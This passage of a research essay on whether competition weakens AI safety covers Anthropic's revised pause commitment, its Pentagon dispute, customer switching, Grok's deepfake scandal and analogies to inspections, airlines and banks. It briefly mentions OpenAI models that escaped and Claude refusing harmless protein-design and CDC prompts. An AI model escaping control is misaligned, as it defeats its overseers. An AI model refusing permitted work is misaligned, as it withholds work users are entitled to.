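Anthropic has also held back a model, Mythos, which found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems and browsers, sometimes for less than $50 a run. The Future of Life Institute lists Mythos among the systems that their developers judged too consequential to release without strong restrictions. Anthropic released a successor with safeguards, Fable 5, to the public in June 2026.

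### A race to the top?

Anthropic has long hoped to start a race to the top, in which a careful firm's example leads its rivals to raise their standards. When it revised its safety policy in 2024, it said it aimed to offer "an example of a framework that others might draw inspiration from".

Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023, and two years later there were thirteen such frameworks. Anthropic's example was one of several influences. OpenAI credits METR, the testing organisation, with first proposing this type of policy, and many developers had made safety commitments to governments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. By 2026, legal deadlines in Europe and the United States were giving companies another reason to publish fuller frameworks.

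In a race to the top, companies can copy a leader's exceptions as well as its safeguards, and this may have happened with clauses about competitors. Anthropic broadened its competitor clause in October 2024. Within six months, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had added references to rivals to safety frameworks that had none, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had included weaker ones in their first frameworks. The companies may also have reached the same idea independently.

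The companies that most needed to follow Anthropic's example have mostly ignored it. Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai had no published framework at the time of the July review. The example seems to have led the industry to adopt a common type of document, which laws could then build on, but not a common limit at which companies would stop.

### Competition or something else?

A company might relax a safety rule because of its rivals, because of a government, or because it has learned that the rule was badly designed. The evidence should look somewhat different in each case.

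A developer worried about rivals would be expected to drop the promises that slow it down and keep those that mostly require paperwork. Anthropic's February revision fits this pattern well, since it removed the promise to wait and added more reports and reviews. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that Anthropic could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". No framework in the GovAI brief openly gives fear of losing business as a reason for its clause, though Anthropic concedes in its policy that safety work can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

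However, a developer that no longer trusted fixed thresholds would have made much the same revision. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has become dangerous. Two weeks before the revision, it reported that ruling out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated AI research was "becoming increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like.

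Companies also seem to loosen their promises when those promises are about to constrain them. Anthropic changed its testing deadline after missing it. In May 2025 it removed sophisticated insiders from the threats its stricter security standard had to stop, eight days before announcing that it had put the standard into use. The February revision came as it was getting hard to rule out that a model had reached one of the company's thresholds. Competition would make a firm more reluctant to accept the burden of a rule at such moments. But a firm may also learn what a rule involves only when it has to comply.

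Political pressure is a less convincing explanation for the February change. Axios noted that the change came during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, but that dispute was about military uses, not pauses, and Anthropic was refusing the government's demands.

Better knowledge of the risks should make some rules stricter and others laxer, and the changes should concern particular dangers. OpenAI's response to its escaped models is the clearest example of such a change. Anthropic's revised threshold for biological weapons may be another. In February the threshold covered models that could significantly help expert teams, and by July it covered models that could replace scarce, world-leading specialists. The new threshold looks harder for a model to reach, though Anthropic says it matches the real threat better.

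The best evidence of why a firm loosened its rules would be how it responds when its rivals become stricter. Anthropic has promised to try to match any rival's safeguard that is much better than its own and that it could adopt at similar cost. OpenAI's new monitoring may be such a safeguard. Anthropic's explanation for the February revision will be more believable if it tightens its rules as its rivals do. But if they tighten theirs and Anthropic still does not restore its promise to pause, their laxity was probably not the main reason it dropped that promise.

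## Whether customers reward or punish the stricter firm

Anthropic's weaker promises about pausing took effect on February 24, 2026. The same day, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to drop two limits on how the Pentagon could use the company's Claude models. Within a week, Anthropic had lost the US government as a customer, and Claude was the most downloaded app in the country.

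### Two limits the Pentagon rejected

According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. Both limits were only written terms, because Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or block any use.

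In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic kept its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance but gave up most of the others. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) gives a different reason for each restriction it kept. The company considered current models so unreliable that using them in fully autonomous weapons would endanger American troops as well as civilians, and it considered mass domestic surveillance a violation of fundamental rights.

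An unreliable weapon can harm the buyer, so the Pentagon had its own reason to leave Claude out of its weapons if it agreed that Claude wasn't ready. It could have done so whatever the contract allowed. A contractual limit on weapons use matters only when buyer and seller disagree, and then the buyer sees the seller overruling its judgement. Surveillance mostly harms people outside the contract, so the Pentagon had no commercial reason to want a limit on it.

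The Pentagon's main complaint was about control. Emil Michael, who negotiated for it, told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception. Thayer (2026) defends this complaint in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. A buyer with that worry sees a safety limit as a defect in the product. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns.

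The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI agreed on February 27 to replace Claude with ChatGPT in classified settings. A January memo from Hegseth had required every Pentagon AI contract to allow any lawful use. OpenAI's agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. It is therefore unclear how much laxer OpenAI's terms were in practice.

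### From a lost contract to a blacklist

The contract itself was small for Anthropic. Spread evenly over two years, $200 million is $25 million a quarter, or about 0.15% of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

The government went much further than cancelling the contract. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems, and announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal letter was narrower. Amodei (2026) said in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the letter covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

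The threat still worried customers. More than 100 businesses contacted Anthropic with concerns, and a partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic feared that the full measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, at least twenty times the Pentagon contract's annual value.

Two courts then reached opposite results. The Californian court suspended the measures in March. On August 27 it ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, and noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. But the Pentagon had also blacklisted Anthropic under a second law, and that case went to a federal appeals court in Washington. In April this court declined to suspend the designation, describing the harm as "a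 relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as MeriTalk reported. On September 25 it upheld the designation two to one. The majority found ample support for the Pentagon's view that continued use of Claude was a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October. Morse (2026) thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

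The Californian court accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers, but objected to the government's attempt to stop other firms from buying from Anthropic. No formal model of AI competition described so far includes a buyer that can try to stop others from buying, and such a buyer makes strictness riskier than the models assume. But the government had no complaint about the quality of Anthropic's work. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the February meeting, and by April, according to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Anthropic's Mythos.

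### Consumers moved towards the stricter firm

The dispute was also a rough natural experiment on consumers, because the two companies' public positions on safety moved sharply apart over one weekend while their products and prices stayed much the same. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) measured the response with data from Sensor Tower, which tracks app use. American downloads of Claude rose by 37% on February 27 and another 51% the next day. On February 28, the number of people uninstalling ChatGPT rose by 295%. Downloads of Google's Gemini, which had no part in the dispute, rose by only 9% over the same period, so a general rise in interest in chatbots cannot explain most of Claude's gain.

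But ChatGPT hardly shrank. Its daily American users fell by 13% that Saturday, but by Sunday were only 2% below the previous week's number. ChatGPT's mobile audience was about 60 times as large as Claude's, so if just one ChatGPT user in 200 had switched, Claude's audience would have grown by 30%. A small group of consumers who care about a seller's principles can therefore greatly help a newcomer while barely affecting the incumbent.

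Some of the new users may have first heard of Claude because the president attacked its maker, and others may have been reacting to the president. Claude was also rising before the blacklisting. It ranked 124th in Apple's American app store on January 28 and had climbed about 100 places by February 22. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) called the long-term effect on Anthropic's business unclear.

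### Did strictness cause Anthropic's growth?

Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported on in November. It grew this much despite entering the market after OpenAI, declaring stricter rules than most of its rivals and losing a government customer over two of them. This is good evidence that a newcomer with stricter declared rules can grow. In the market-entry model, such a firm could never catch an incumbent with unlimited data.

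Showing that the rules caused the growth is much harder, because Anthropic was already growing before the dispute came to a head. Ramp, a company that handles business payments, publishes the share of its American customers that pay each AI developer. Anthropic's share rose from about 4% at the start of 2025 to 14.3% in October, according to Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* (2025). Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* describes a further jump the following January.

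| Month | Firms paying Anthropic | Firms paying OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 14.3% | 35.8% |
| January 2026 | 19.5% | 35.9% |
| February 2026 | 24.4% | 34.4% |
| March 2026 | 30.6% | 35.2% |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | 32.3% |
| October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% |

The March figures are calculated from the April changes reported in Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, and could be slightly off if Ramp later revised its data. Anthropic gained 4.9 points in February, nearly all of it before the blacklisting, and about 6.2 in March. The dispute may have added a point or two, or growth may have continued to accelerate. OpenAI's share apparently rose in March, the month after consumers deleted its app in protest, so business customers don't seem to have joined that protest, at least not immediately.

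A more likely cause of Anthropic's growth is that it sold the product that companies most wanted. Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) concludes that "money follows capability", and dates the boom in AI agents to the release of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, but Ramp's data support the point about agents. Ramp's lead economist finds in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) that engineering teams account for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp can assign to a department, and that 1% of businesses provide 80% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue from Ramp's customers. Anthropic's growth therefore mostly reflects what a few heavy users of coding tools want.

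Those users seldom run into Anthropic's strictest safeguards. Claude refused far more of the harmless protein-design prompts than Google's Gemini did, but few programmers design proteins, and an AI firm's refusals lose it sales only among customers who ask for what it refuses. Menlo estimates that Anthropic's share of business spending on direct access to models still rose from 40% to 55% in a year, while Google's fell from 21% to 9%.

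Anthropic was also short of computing power. Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?* describes the company as turning away revenue in early 2026 because it could not serve everyone who wanted to buy. A firm in that position loses little revenue when a customer leaves over a safety rule, because another customer is waiting. A firm with spare capacity could lose much more from the same rule.

The Ramp article also comes closest to separating the effect of safety from the effects of price and quality. Among businesses buying AI for the first time and choosing between Anthropic and OpenAI, about 70% chose Anthropic, although OpenAI's coding tool was cheaper and about as good. Something besides price and measured performance seems to have attracted them. Ramp suggests that Anthropic had become "cool", partly because of the contrast with OpenAI over the Pentagon. That appeal could include approval of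 the limits Anthropic set, but it could equally be fashion, or the enthusiasm of engineers who had used Claude earlier. When Ramp listed the threats to Anthropic's lead in the spring, it named costs, outages, usage limits and cheaper models, but not safety.

Sales figures alone may never show whether customers reward or punish the stricter firm, because some safety work also improves the product. For example, Anthropic trains Claude to follow people's intentions more reliably, and a programmer would pay for that even without caring about anyone else's safety.

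### What Grok's failures cost xAI

Grok, xAI's chatbot, is the opposite case. In late 2025 and early 2026, people on the social network X could ask it to undress real people in photographs. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that at least 23,000 of the resulting images were sexualised images of children. In June 2026, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that sexualised fakes of famous women were still on the platform.

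xAI gained business customers after the scandal. The share of firms in Ramp's data that paid xAI rose from under 2% in February 2026 to 6.3% in October, after the company had merged into SpaceX. The October figure was up 2.2 points in a single month. Kharazian credits its coding product, a popular consumer agent and its large supply of computing power. We can't tell how fast xAI would have grown without the scandal, but a firm can evidently have one of the industry's worst safety failures and still more than triple its business customers within the year.

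The pictures harmed the women and children shown in them, most of whom had bought nothing from xAI. A company that uses Grok to write software loses nothing, except perhaps some embarrassment, when someone else uses it to make such a picture. xAI faces consequences mainly from courts and governments.

SpaceX has incurred some of that cost. *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* (Zeff and Dave, 2026) reported that the company had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses, partly because of complaints about Grok's images. Even if all of it were for Grok, it would be about 8% of the $6.4 billion that SpaceX's AI business lost in 2025 (Morningstar, *SpaceX's IPO filing*). SpaceX also warned investors that inquiries into the images could lead to a loss of access to some markets, "which has occurred in the past" (The Star, *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries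 into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market access*, 2026).

Fines could be larger. Ofcom, the British regulator, opened an investigation of X in January that could end in a fine of up to 10% of X's worldwide revenue (Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on the case in October, and Vergnolle was still waiting for the outcome of the European Union's investigation in December. Penalties that arrive a year or more later do little to discourage a firm trying to win customers now.

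### How much business cheap Chinese models have taken

Chinese developers have won a large share of AI use but only a small share of revenue. In the week of November 2 to 8, 2026, Chinese models processed 55% of the tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models. They had been ahead of American models for 28 weeks, according to 凤凰网's *美国企业开源AI支出89%流向中国模型，调用量连续28周超美国* (2026). But OpenRouter is only one channel, and companies that rely on a single American provider can buy directly from that provider.

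Menlo's broader survey covered nearly 400 American business buyers. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), a report on the survey, gives these figures for open-weight models at American companies.

| | September 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens used | 11% | 19% |
| Share of spending on models | 6% | 4% |

Chinese developers received 89% of that spending, or about 3.6% of what American companies spent on models. The two shares differ because open-weight models cost an average of $0.13 per million tokens and closed models $0.70. If every open-weight token had instead gone to a closed model at full price, closed developers would have earned about 23% more. They probably lost much less business than that, because companies use more tokens when tokens are cheap. This estimate leaves out any price cuts American developers made to keep customers.

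Those price cuts may matter more than the lost customers. The average price per million tokens in Ramp's data fell 41% between March and late summer 2026. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* attributes the shift in spending mainly to price cuts by OpenAI and Anthropic and to companies choosing those firms' cheaper models. It finds little role for Chinese models, since at most 6.4% of companies that paid for AI used the services that supply open-weight models.

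Some companies saved a lot by switching. Lindy, a start-up with 25 employees, had been spending more on Claude than on salaries. In June it moved to DeepSeek's V4 model and reported that its costs fell by about 95%. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, made Z.ai's GLM 5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 the default models for its engineers and cut its AI spending by nearly half. Cursor, an American coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, according to 凤凰网's *美国AI风投报告* (2026).

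These companies chose the models for their low prices, and there is no sign that they wanted weaker safeguards. GLM 5.2 refused none of SaferAI's risky tasks, but Coinbase uses it for routine work such as reviewing code and summarising documents, where a model would have little to refuse. Moonshot, whose earlier Kimi model refused the most biology prompts, took 61% of the open-weight spending in Menlo's survey, compared with 11% for GLM. A stricter firm can still lose sales to a laxer one on price, and its strictness contributes to the loss if safety work raises its prices. But the price gap is too wide for safety work to explain much of it. Even if safety work accounted for a fifth of a closed model's price, removing it would lower the price only from $0.70 to $0.56.

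### Which failures buyers look for

When Lindy changed models, it reported that the share of successful calls stayed the same and the delay rose slightly. Failed calls and delays affect Lindy and its customers, so a buyer has good reason to measure them and pay to avoid them. A buyer has much less reason to ask whether the same model would help a stranger make a weapon.

Buyers also notice when safeguards get in their way. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to adapt the model, and nothing in the court record suggests that the agency was unhappy with the result. A strict firm can keep a customer it can identify and trust by relaxing a safeguard for that customer rather than for everyone. The Pentagon also had looser terms than ordinary customers, until it asked Anthropic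 to remove the last two limits.

A survey could separate these motives better than sales data can. Buyers would choose between pairs of AI models that differed at random in price, accuracy, and the risks of costly mistakes for the buyer and harm to strangers. Their choices would show how much extra they would pay to reduce each risk. Bartling and Weber's laboratory buyers often paid to protect a stranger, and some of the people who deleted ChatGPT may have had a similar motive. But both groups were spending their own money, and a manager who buys software for a company has to justify the price to someone else.

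Customer service may soon provide a test of the narrower motive. Kharazian reports that support teams' share of AI spending rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. These buyers bear the cost of a chatbot's bad advice, so they have an unusually clear reason to pay for a safer model, but Kharazian expects them to be good candidates for cheaper, faster ones. If they choose the cheapest models and keep them even after expensive mistakes, the demand for safety that Tsoy's model relies on is weak even where the buyer bears the harm.

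## Evidence from other industries

Businesses have been choosing between stricter and laxer AI developers for only a few years, and nobody can yet count the resulting harm. Older industries have longer records, and researchers have measured how competition affected car inspections, airline maintenance and bank lending.

### Inspectors who pass dirty cars

New York State requires emissions tests for cars and licenses private garages to do them. The state fixes the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't compete on price, but they can attract customers by passing cars that should fail. The driver avoids a repair and the garage keeps a customer whose later repairs may be worth thousands of dollars, while people nearby breathe more polluted air.

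Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million car emissions tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. They compared cars of the same model and similar age and mileage at stations with different numbers of rivals within 0.2 miles. Each additional rival raised the pass rate, which averaged 93%, by 0.089 percentage points, or about one in 80 of the cars that would otherwise have failed. The first rival probably had about three times this effect, and pass rates kept rising up to about the sixth. Even a few wrongly passed cars matter, because the dirtiest 1% of cars produce about a fifth of all emissions.

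Strict stations lost customers. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year, and stations with more rivals were more likely to lose these drivers.

Stations do not choose their locations at random, so Bennett and colleagues do not claim the results prove that competition caused the leniency. But several comparisons suggest that it did. Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles did not become more lenient when other stations were nearby. Competition also made no difference to the pass rates of luxury cars, whose owners seldom switch stations.

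The most useful comparison is between older and newer cars. A mechanic can hide a fault by erasing the car's computer memory, but this leaves some of the car's self-checks incomplete. The rules allow two incomplete checks in cars from model years 1996 to 2000 but only one in newer cars, so cheating is harder with newer cars. Each additional rival raised the pass rate by about 0.25 points for older cars and had almost no effect for newer ones. Drivers of both wanted to pass, and the stations had the same rivals, so the stricter test seems to have removed the effect of competition. Ordinary enforcement had not removed that effect for older cars, although in 2010 alone the state carried out nearly 7,000 audits, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

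Bennett and colleagues also conclude that new stations lead the race to the bottom, but their estimates support this only for stations with many nearby rivals. As the number of rivals increased, pass rates rose about four times as steeply at stations in their first year as at established ones. But among stations with no rivals, the pass rate was almost one percentage point lower at new stations than at established ones. By these figures, new stations were more lenient only if they had at least five rivals within 0.2 miles, and only about 6% of all stations did. Jagadeesan and colleagues' assumption that an entrant is the laxer firm therefore held in New York only in the most crowded places.

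A chatbot that refuses a dangerous request is in a similar position to an inspector who fails a car. The customer notices at once and can go elsewhere, while strangers bear most of the harm if the answer is too lenient. But drivers want little from an inspection except a pass, whereas AI customers also care about price and ability, which helps explain how Anthropic could grow while its models refused more than most. *Competition and Misconduct* (Thanassoulis, 2023) shows in a formal model that markets with many small firms can resist misconduct if firms respond to new rivals by specialising. AI developers have much more room to specialise than garages that all sell the same test at the same price. However, a lenient AI developer may break only its own promises, whereas a lenient inspector breaks the law.

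### Airlines with falling profits

The US government controlled air fares until 1978, and economists had argued that this made airlines compete on service. When the controls ended, many people feared that airlines would cut back on safety, which passengers cannot easily see. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested one way this could happen by checking whether an airline had more accidents after a year of low profits. The data covered 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986.

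More profitable airlines had fewer accidents, though the difference was modest. When an airline's operating margin (profit before interest and tax, as a share of revenue) was 7.6 points higher, its accident rate the next year was 7.4% lower. For a typical airline in the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million flights instead of 3.42. This estimate falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. It became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with itself in other years, which makes it less likely that good management explains both the profits and the safety. The same rise in margin went with 16% to 21% fewer accidents at the smallest airlines in the sample but had no clear effect at the largest. There were too few accidents to confirm this difference between small and large airlines, but Rose found a similar and much clearer one in reports of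 less serious incidents.

Even so, accident rates did not rise after 1978. One reason is that flying was becoming safer anyway, by about 7% a year on Rose's estimates. If deregulation had cut every airline's margin by 5 points, the accident rate would have risen by about 5%, which is less than the usual improvement in a single year. Competition can therefore make an industry less safe than it would otherwise have been, even while its safety record improves. The same could happen in AI, so models becoming more reliable each year would not show that competition was harmless.

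Later work complicates the link between profit and safety. Madsen studied 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found, according to Brigham Young University, that they were safest when their profits were far above or far below target. For every 10% that an airline's results differed from its target, an accident was 7% less likely. If he is right, firms are most tempted to cut corners on safety when they are close to a goal they might just reach. An AI developer close to releasing a model before a rival could be in that position, even if it has plenty of money.

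Airlines have strong reasons to be safe. A crash kills the airline's own customers and crew and is almost impossible to hide. As Rose points out, passengers, employees and insurers have reason to penalise an unsafe airline, and the Federal Aviation Administration sets standards and inspects airlines. AI failures that hurt the buyer, such as a coding tool that deletes a company's files, are the closest parallel. But when a model helps someone commit a crime, the customer may be the criminal, and investigators may never learn which model was involved.

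Reports of near misses are harder to interpret than crashes. At the largest airlines, higher profits were associated with more reported incidents, but Rose warns that careful airlines may simply report more of them. Comparisons of AI companies could have the same flaw, since OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed accounts of their own lapses, and a developer that published nothing might look safer than either.

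### Banks with less to lose

Banking helps explain why lower profits might make a firm reckless. A bank's charter, its licence to operate, is valuable to the owners if they expect good future profits, and they lose it if the bank fails. Suppose the charter is worth 50, and the bank can make a risky loan with an even chance of earning 30 or ruining the bank. If other people bear the remaining losses, the owners' expected gain is 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 50 = −10, so they refuse the loan. If competition reduces the charter's value to 20, their expected gain is 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 20 = 5, so they make it.

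Keeley's *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990) used this reasoning to explain why American banks got into trouble in the early 1980s, after decades in which deposit insurance had seemed to work well. His 1988 working paper of the same title used data on 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. Keeley found that banks took more risk as their charters lost value. But many other things changed in those years, so the link could have had another cause.

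Carlson, Correia and Luck (2022), in *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability*, studied something closer to an experiment. In the late nineteenth century, the founders of a nationally chartered American bank needed $50,000 in capital, or $100,000 if the town had more than 6,000 people at the last census. Existing banks did not have to raise any more. A town that grew from 5,900 people to 6,100 therefore became harder for new banks to enter, while a similar town that stopped at 5,950 did not. *Once Upon a Time in the Banking Sector* (2019), a Liberty Street Economics blog post by the same economists, adds that there was no deposit insurance or central bank, so banks could not count on a rescue.

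Calef, Chzhen and colleagues (2023), in *A Comment on "The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability"*, reran the analysis. They summarise the published effects of the higher requirement over the following ten years:

| Outcome | Effect in towns that were harder to enter |
|---|---|
| New national banks per town | 0.21 to 0.27 fewer |
| Growth in existing banks' loans | 12 to 15 points lower |
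| Share of existing banks that failed | about 8 points lower |

Competition brought more credit and more failures. The size of the effect on failures is uncertain, since a 2019 draft put it at 5 points. Calef and colleagues reproduced nearly all the results, but found that several lost statistical significance without the extreme values.

Carlson and colleagues found, in a draft paper, that existing banks in towns that were easier to enter lent more even if no new bank arrived, apparently to discourage potential rivals. Anthropic likewise relaxed its promise to pause because of what it expected rivals to do.

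Founders who could not raise $100,000 could also apply for a state charter, which often required less capital. Carlson and colleagues found no significant increase in the number of these laxer banks in towns above 6,000 people, where one would expect them to fill the gap. State banks could not issue notes on the same terms as national banks, had weaker links to other banks, and had a reputation for being less safe. Depositors had good reason to care about that reputation because they could lose their savings in an unsafe bank, whereas buyers of AI models have less reason to care about dangers to strangers.

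Other studies of banking disagree about the effect of competition on risk. *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?* (Jiang, Levine and Lin, 2023) finds that stronger competition materially raised risk at American banks by reducing their profits and the value of their charters. But earlier research by Jayaratne and Strahan, which Carlson and colleagues review, found that banking became safer after states let banks open more branches. Statistical summaries of dozens of studies find an average effect close to zero. Competition may also make banks' problems easier to see. *Competition and bank opacity*, also by Jiang, Levine and Lin, reports that banks under more competitive pressure had to correct their published accounts less often.

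The comparison with AI is closest for disasters large enough to bankrupt the developer, and weaker for what makes a firm cautious. A bank's charter is valuable because of its existing business, while much of an AI developer's value may depend on winning a race that is still going on. In the example above, if the risky loan could earn 100 instead of 30, even the owners with the valuable charter would make it.

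### One privacy law for large and small firms

The banks' capital rule made entry harder by design, but a rule that treats every firm alike can have a similar effect by accident. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, enforced since May 2018, gives firms of all sizes broadly the same duties for handling personal data. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg tracked the outside technology companies that more than 27,000 leading websites used for jobs such as advertising and measuring traffic.

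In the week after enforcement began, websites used 15% fewer of these vendors for EU visitors. They were more likely to keep the largest ones, so market concentration rose by 17%. Economists usually measure concentration by squaring each firm's market share and adding the results. If four vendors have shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the total is 0.30. If the smallest disappears and the others keep their relative sizes, the total rises to about 0.36, an increase of 19%. Most of the 17% increase came from vendors that use personal data, especially those owned by Google and Facebook.

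By the end of 2018, total vendor use and concentration had returned to roughly their earlier levels, though the effect lasted among advertising vendors, which regulators watched most closely. Websites may have at first dropped any vendor they were unsure about, then added vendors again as fines came to seem unlikely. The law may therefore have concentrated the market only where firms thought fines were likely.

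A hospital or bank that is responsible for the AI model it uses could react in the same way and choose the best-known provider. In Jagadeesan and colleagues' model, equal rules remove a newcomer's advantage, and the effects of the privacy law suggest that such rules can also put newcomers at a disadvantage. But a website can quickly drop an advertising vendor and still work, while a company that has built a product on an AI model would have to replace that model with another, so its choice would depend much more on which models were good enough.

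### When governments compete

Governments also compete for business, and a race to the bottom in their laws could weaken the rules for every firm. *Trading Up*, a 1995 book by the political scientist David Vogel, describes how competition can also raise standards, which he called the California effect. Federal law let California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States. Carmakers did not want to lose such a large market, so they built cars that met its limits, and then had less reason to oppose the same limits elsewhere. Other states adopted California's rules, and Congress moved national standards towards them in 1990. German carmakers that already built cleaner cars for America stood to gain from strict European rules, and Germany pushed for them.

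Whether standards rise or fall seems to depend partly on what a rule covers. A rule about a product applies to everyone who wants to sell it in that market, so a firm cannot avoid the rule by moving its factory. A rule about how a firm makes its product, such as a limit on factory smoke or a right to form a union, applies only where the factory is. Most worries about a race to the bottom are about this second kind of rule.

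The evidence on pollution is less alarming than the theory of a race to the bottom. Fredriksson and Millimet found in 2002 that American states tended to tighten their environmental rules when neighbours with already strict rules did so, but did not react to changes in neighbours with lax rules. David Konisky studied enforcement in 2007 and found that states responded to the states they competed with for investment, but they responded to stricter rivals as well as laxer ones, which is not what a race to the bottom would produce.

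There is more evidence of a downward pull in labour standards. Davies and Vadlamannati studied 135 countries from 1985 to 2002 and found that when standards fell in some countries, they tended to fall in others. The link was stronger for workplace practices than for laws. Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash studied 90 developing countries over almost the same period and found an upward pull through trade. Countries that exported to places with strong labour laws tended to have stronger laws themselves, but the effect on practice was weaker. The two studies suggest that strict standards spread more easily in laws, and lax standards more easily in enforcement. A study of whether AI rules are in a race to the bottom would therefore need to measure inspections and fines as well as statutes.

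A rule about the AI products sold in a country could spread as California's exhaust limits did, since a developer has to comply wherever it is based. A rule about how companies train models is more like a labour standard, because a company could do its training elsewhere. The California effect is also weaker for software than for cars. A carmaker saves money by building one engine for every market, but an AI company can switch a filter on for users in one country and leave it off for everyone else at almost no cost. Safety measures built into a model's training are more likely to spread, because training a separate model for each country would be expensive.

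### What decides the direction

The industries differ in whether customers want leniency, whether failures are visible, who pays for them and how well a regulator can check.

| Case | Do customers want leniency? | Are failures visible? | Who pays for them? | How good are the checks? | Effect of competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection of older cars | Yes | Rarely | The public | Easy to cheat | More wrongful passes |
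| Inspection of newer cars | Yes | Rarely | The public | Harder to cheat | Almost none |
| Airlines after 1978 | No | Yes, at once | Passengers, crew and the airline | Strong | No rise in accidents |
| Nineteenth-century banks | Borrowers did | Often only in a crisis | Owners and depositors | Limited | More failures |

The evidence is strongest for the effect of better checks, because both groups of cars went to the same stations and came from much the same customers. The effects of the other differences are harder to separate. Airlines have visible failures, a strong regulator and customers who want safety, and we cannot tell from their record which of these matters most.

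AI products differ in which of these cases they resemble. Competition should do little harm to the reliability of a coding tool, and may even improve it, because buyers want reliability and can check it. Refusals of dangerous requests are most like the inspection of older cars. For refusals, better tests would probably do more good than fewer competitors. New York protected the inspection of newer cars by accepting only one incomplete self-check instead of two, without having to close any garages.

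A test of an AI model is harder to design than a car inspection, because a new model may have dangerous abilities that no existing test covers, while an inspector measures the same few things in every car. The risk of an extreme disaster is even harder to check. Rose combined fatal and non-fatal accidents because fatal ones were too rare to study precisely, and an AI regulator cannot wait for several catastrophes to find out which developers were careless.

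## Laws that cover some developers and not others

Lawmakers have no simple safety test for AI models, so they mostly decide which developers to regulate by the size of their models, measured by the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The European Union sets its main threshold at 10^25 operations. California and New York set theirs ten times higher, at 10^26.

A common rule of thumb is that training a model takes about six operations per active parameter per training token. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. This implies about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. A model that competed with the best American models of its time would therefore fall below all three thresholds.

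### What the three laws require

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Providers must publish a summary of their training data and keep technical documents, though open-weight developers are exempt from some of the documentation requirements. If training a model took more than 10^25 operations, its provider must also test it for severe risks, reduce those risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can extend these duties to a smaller model that it considers equally capable or influential.

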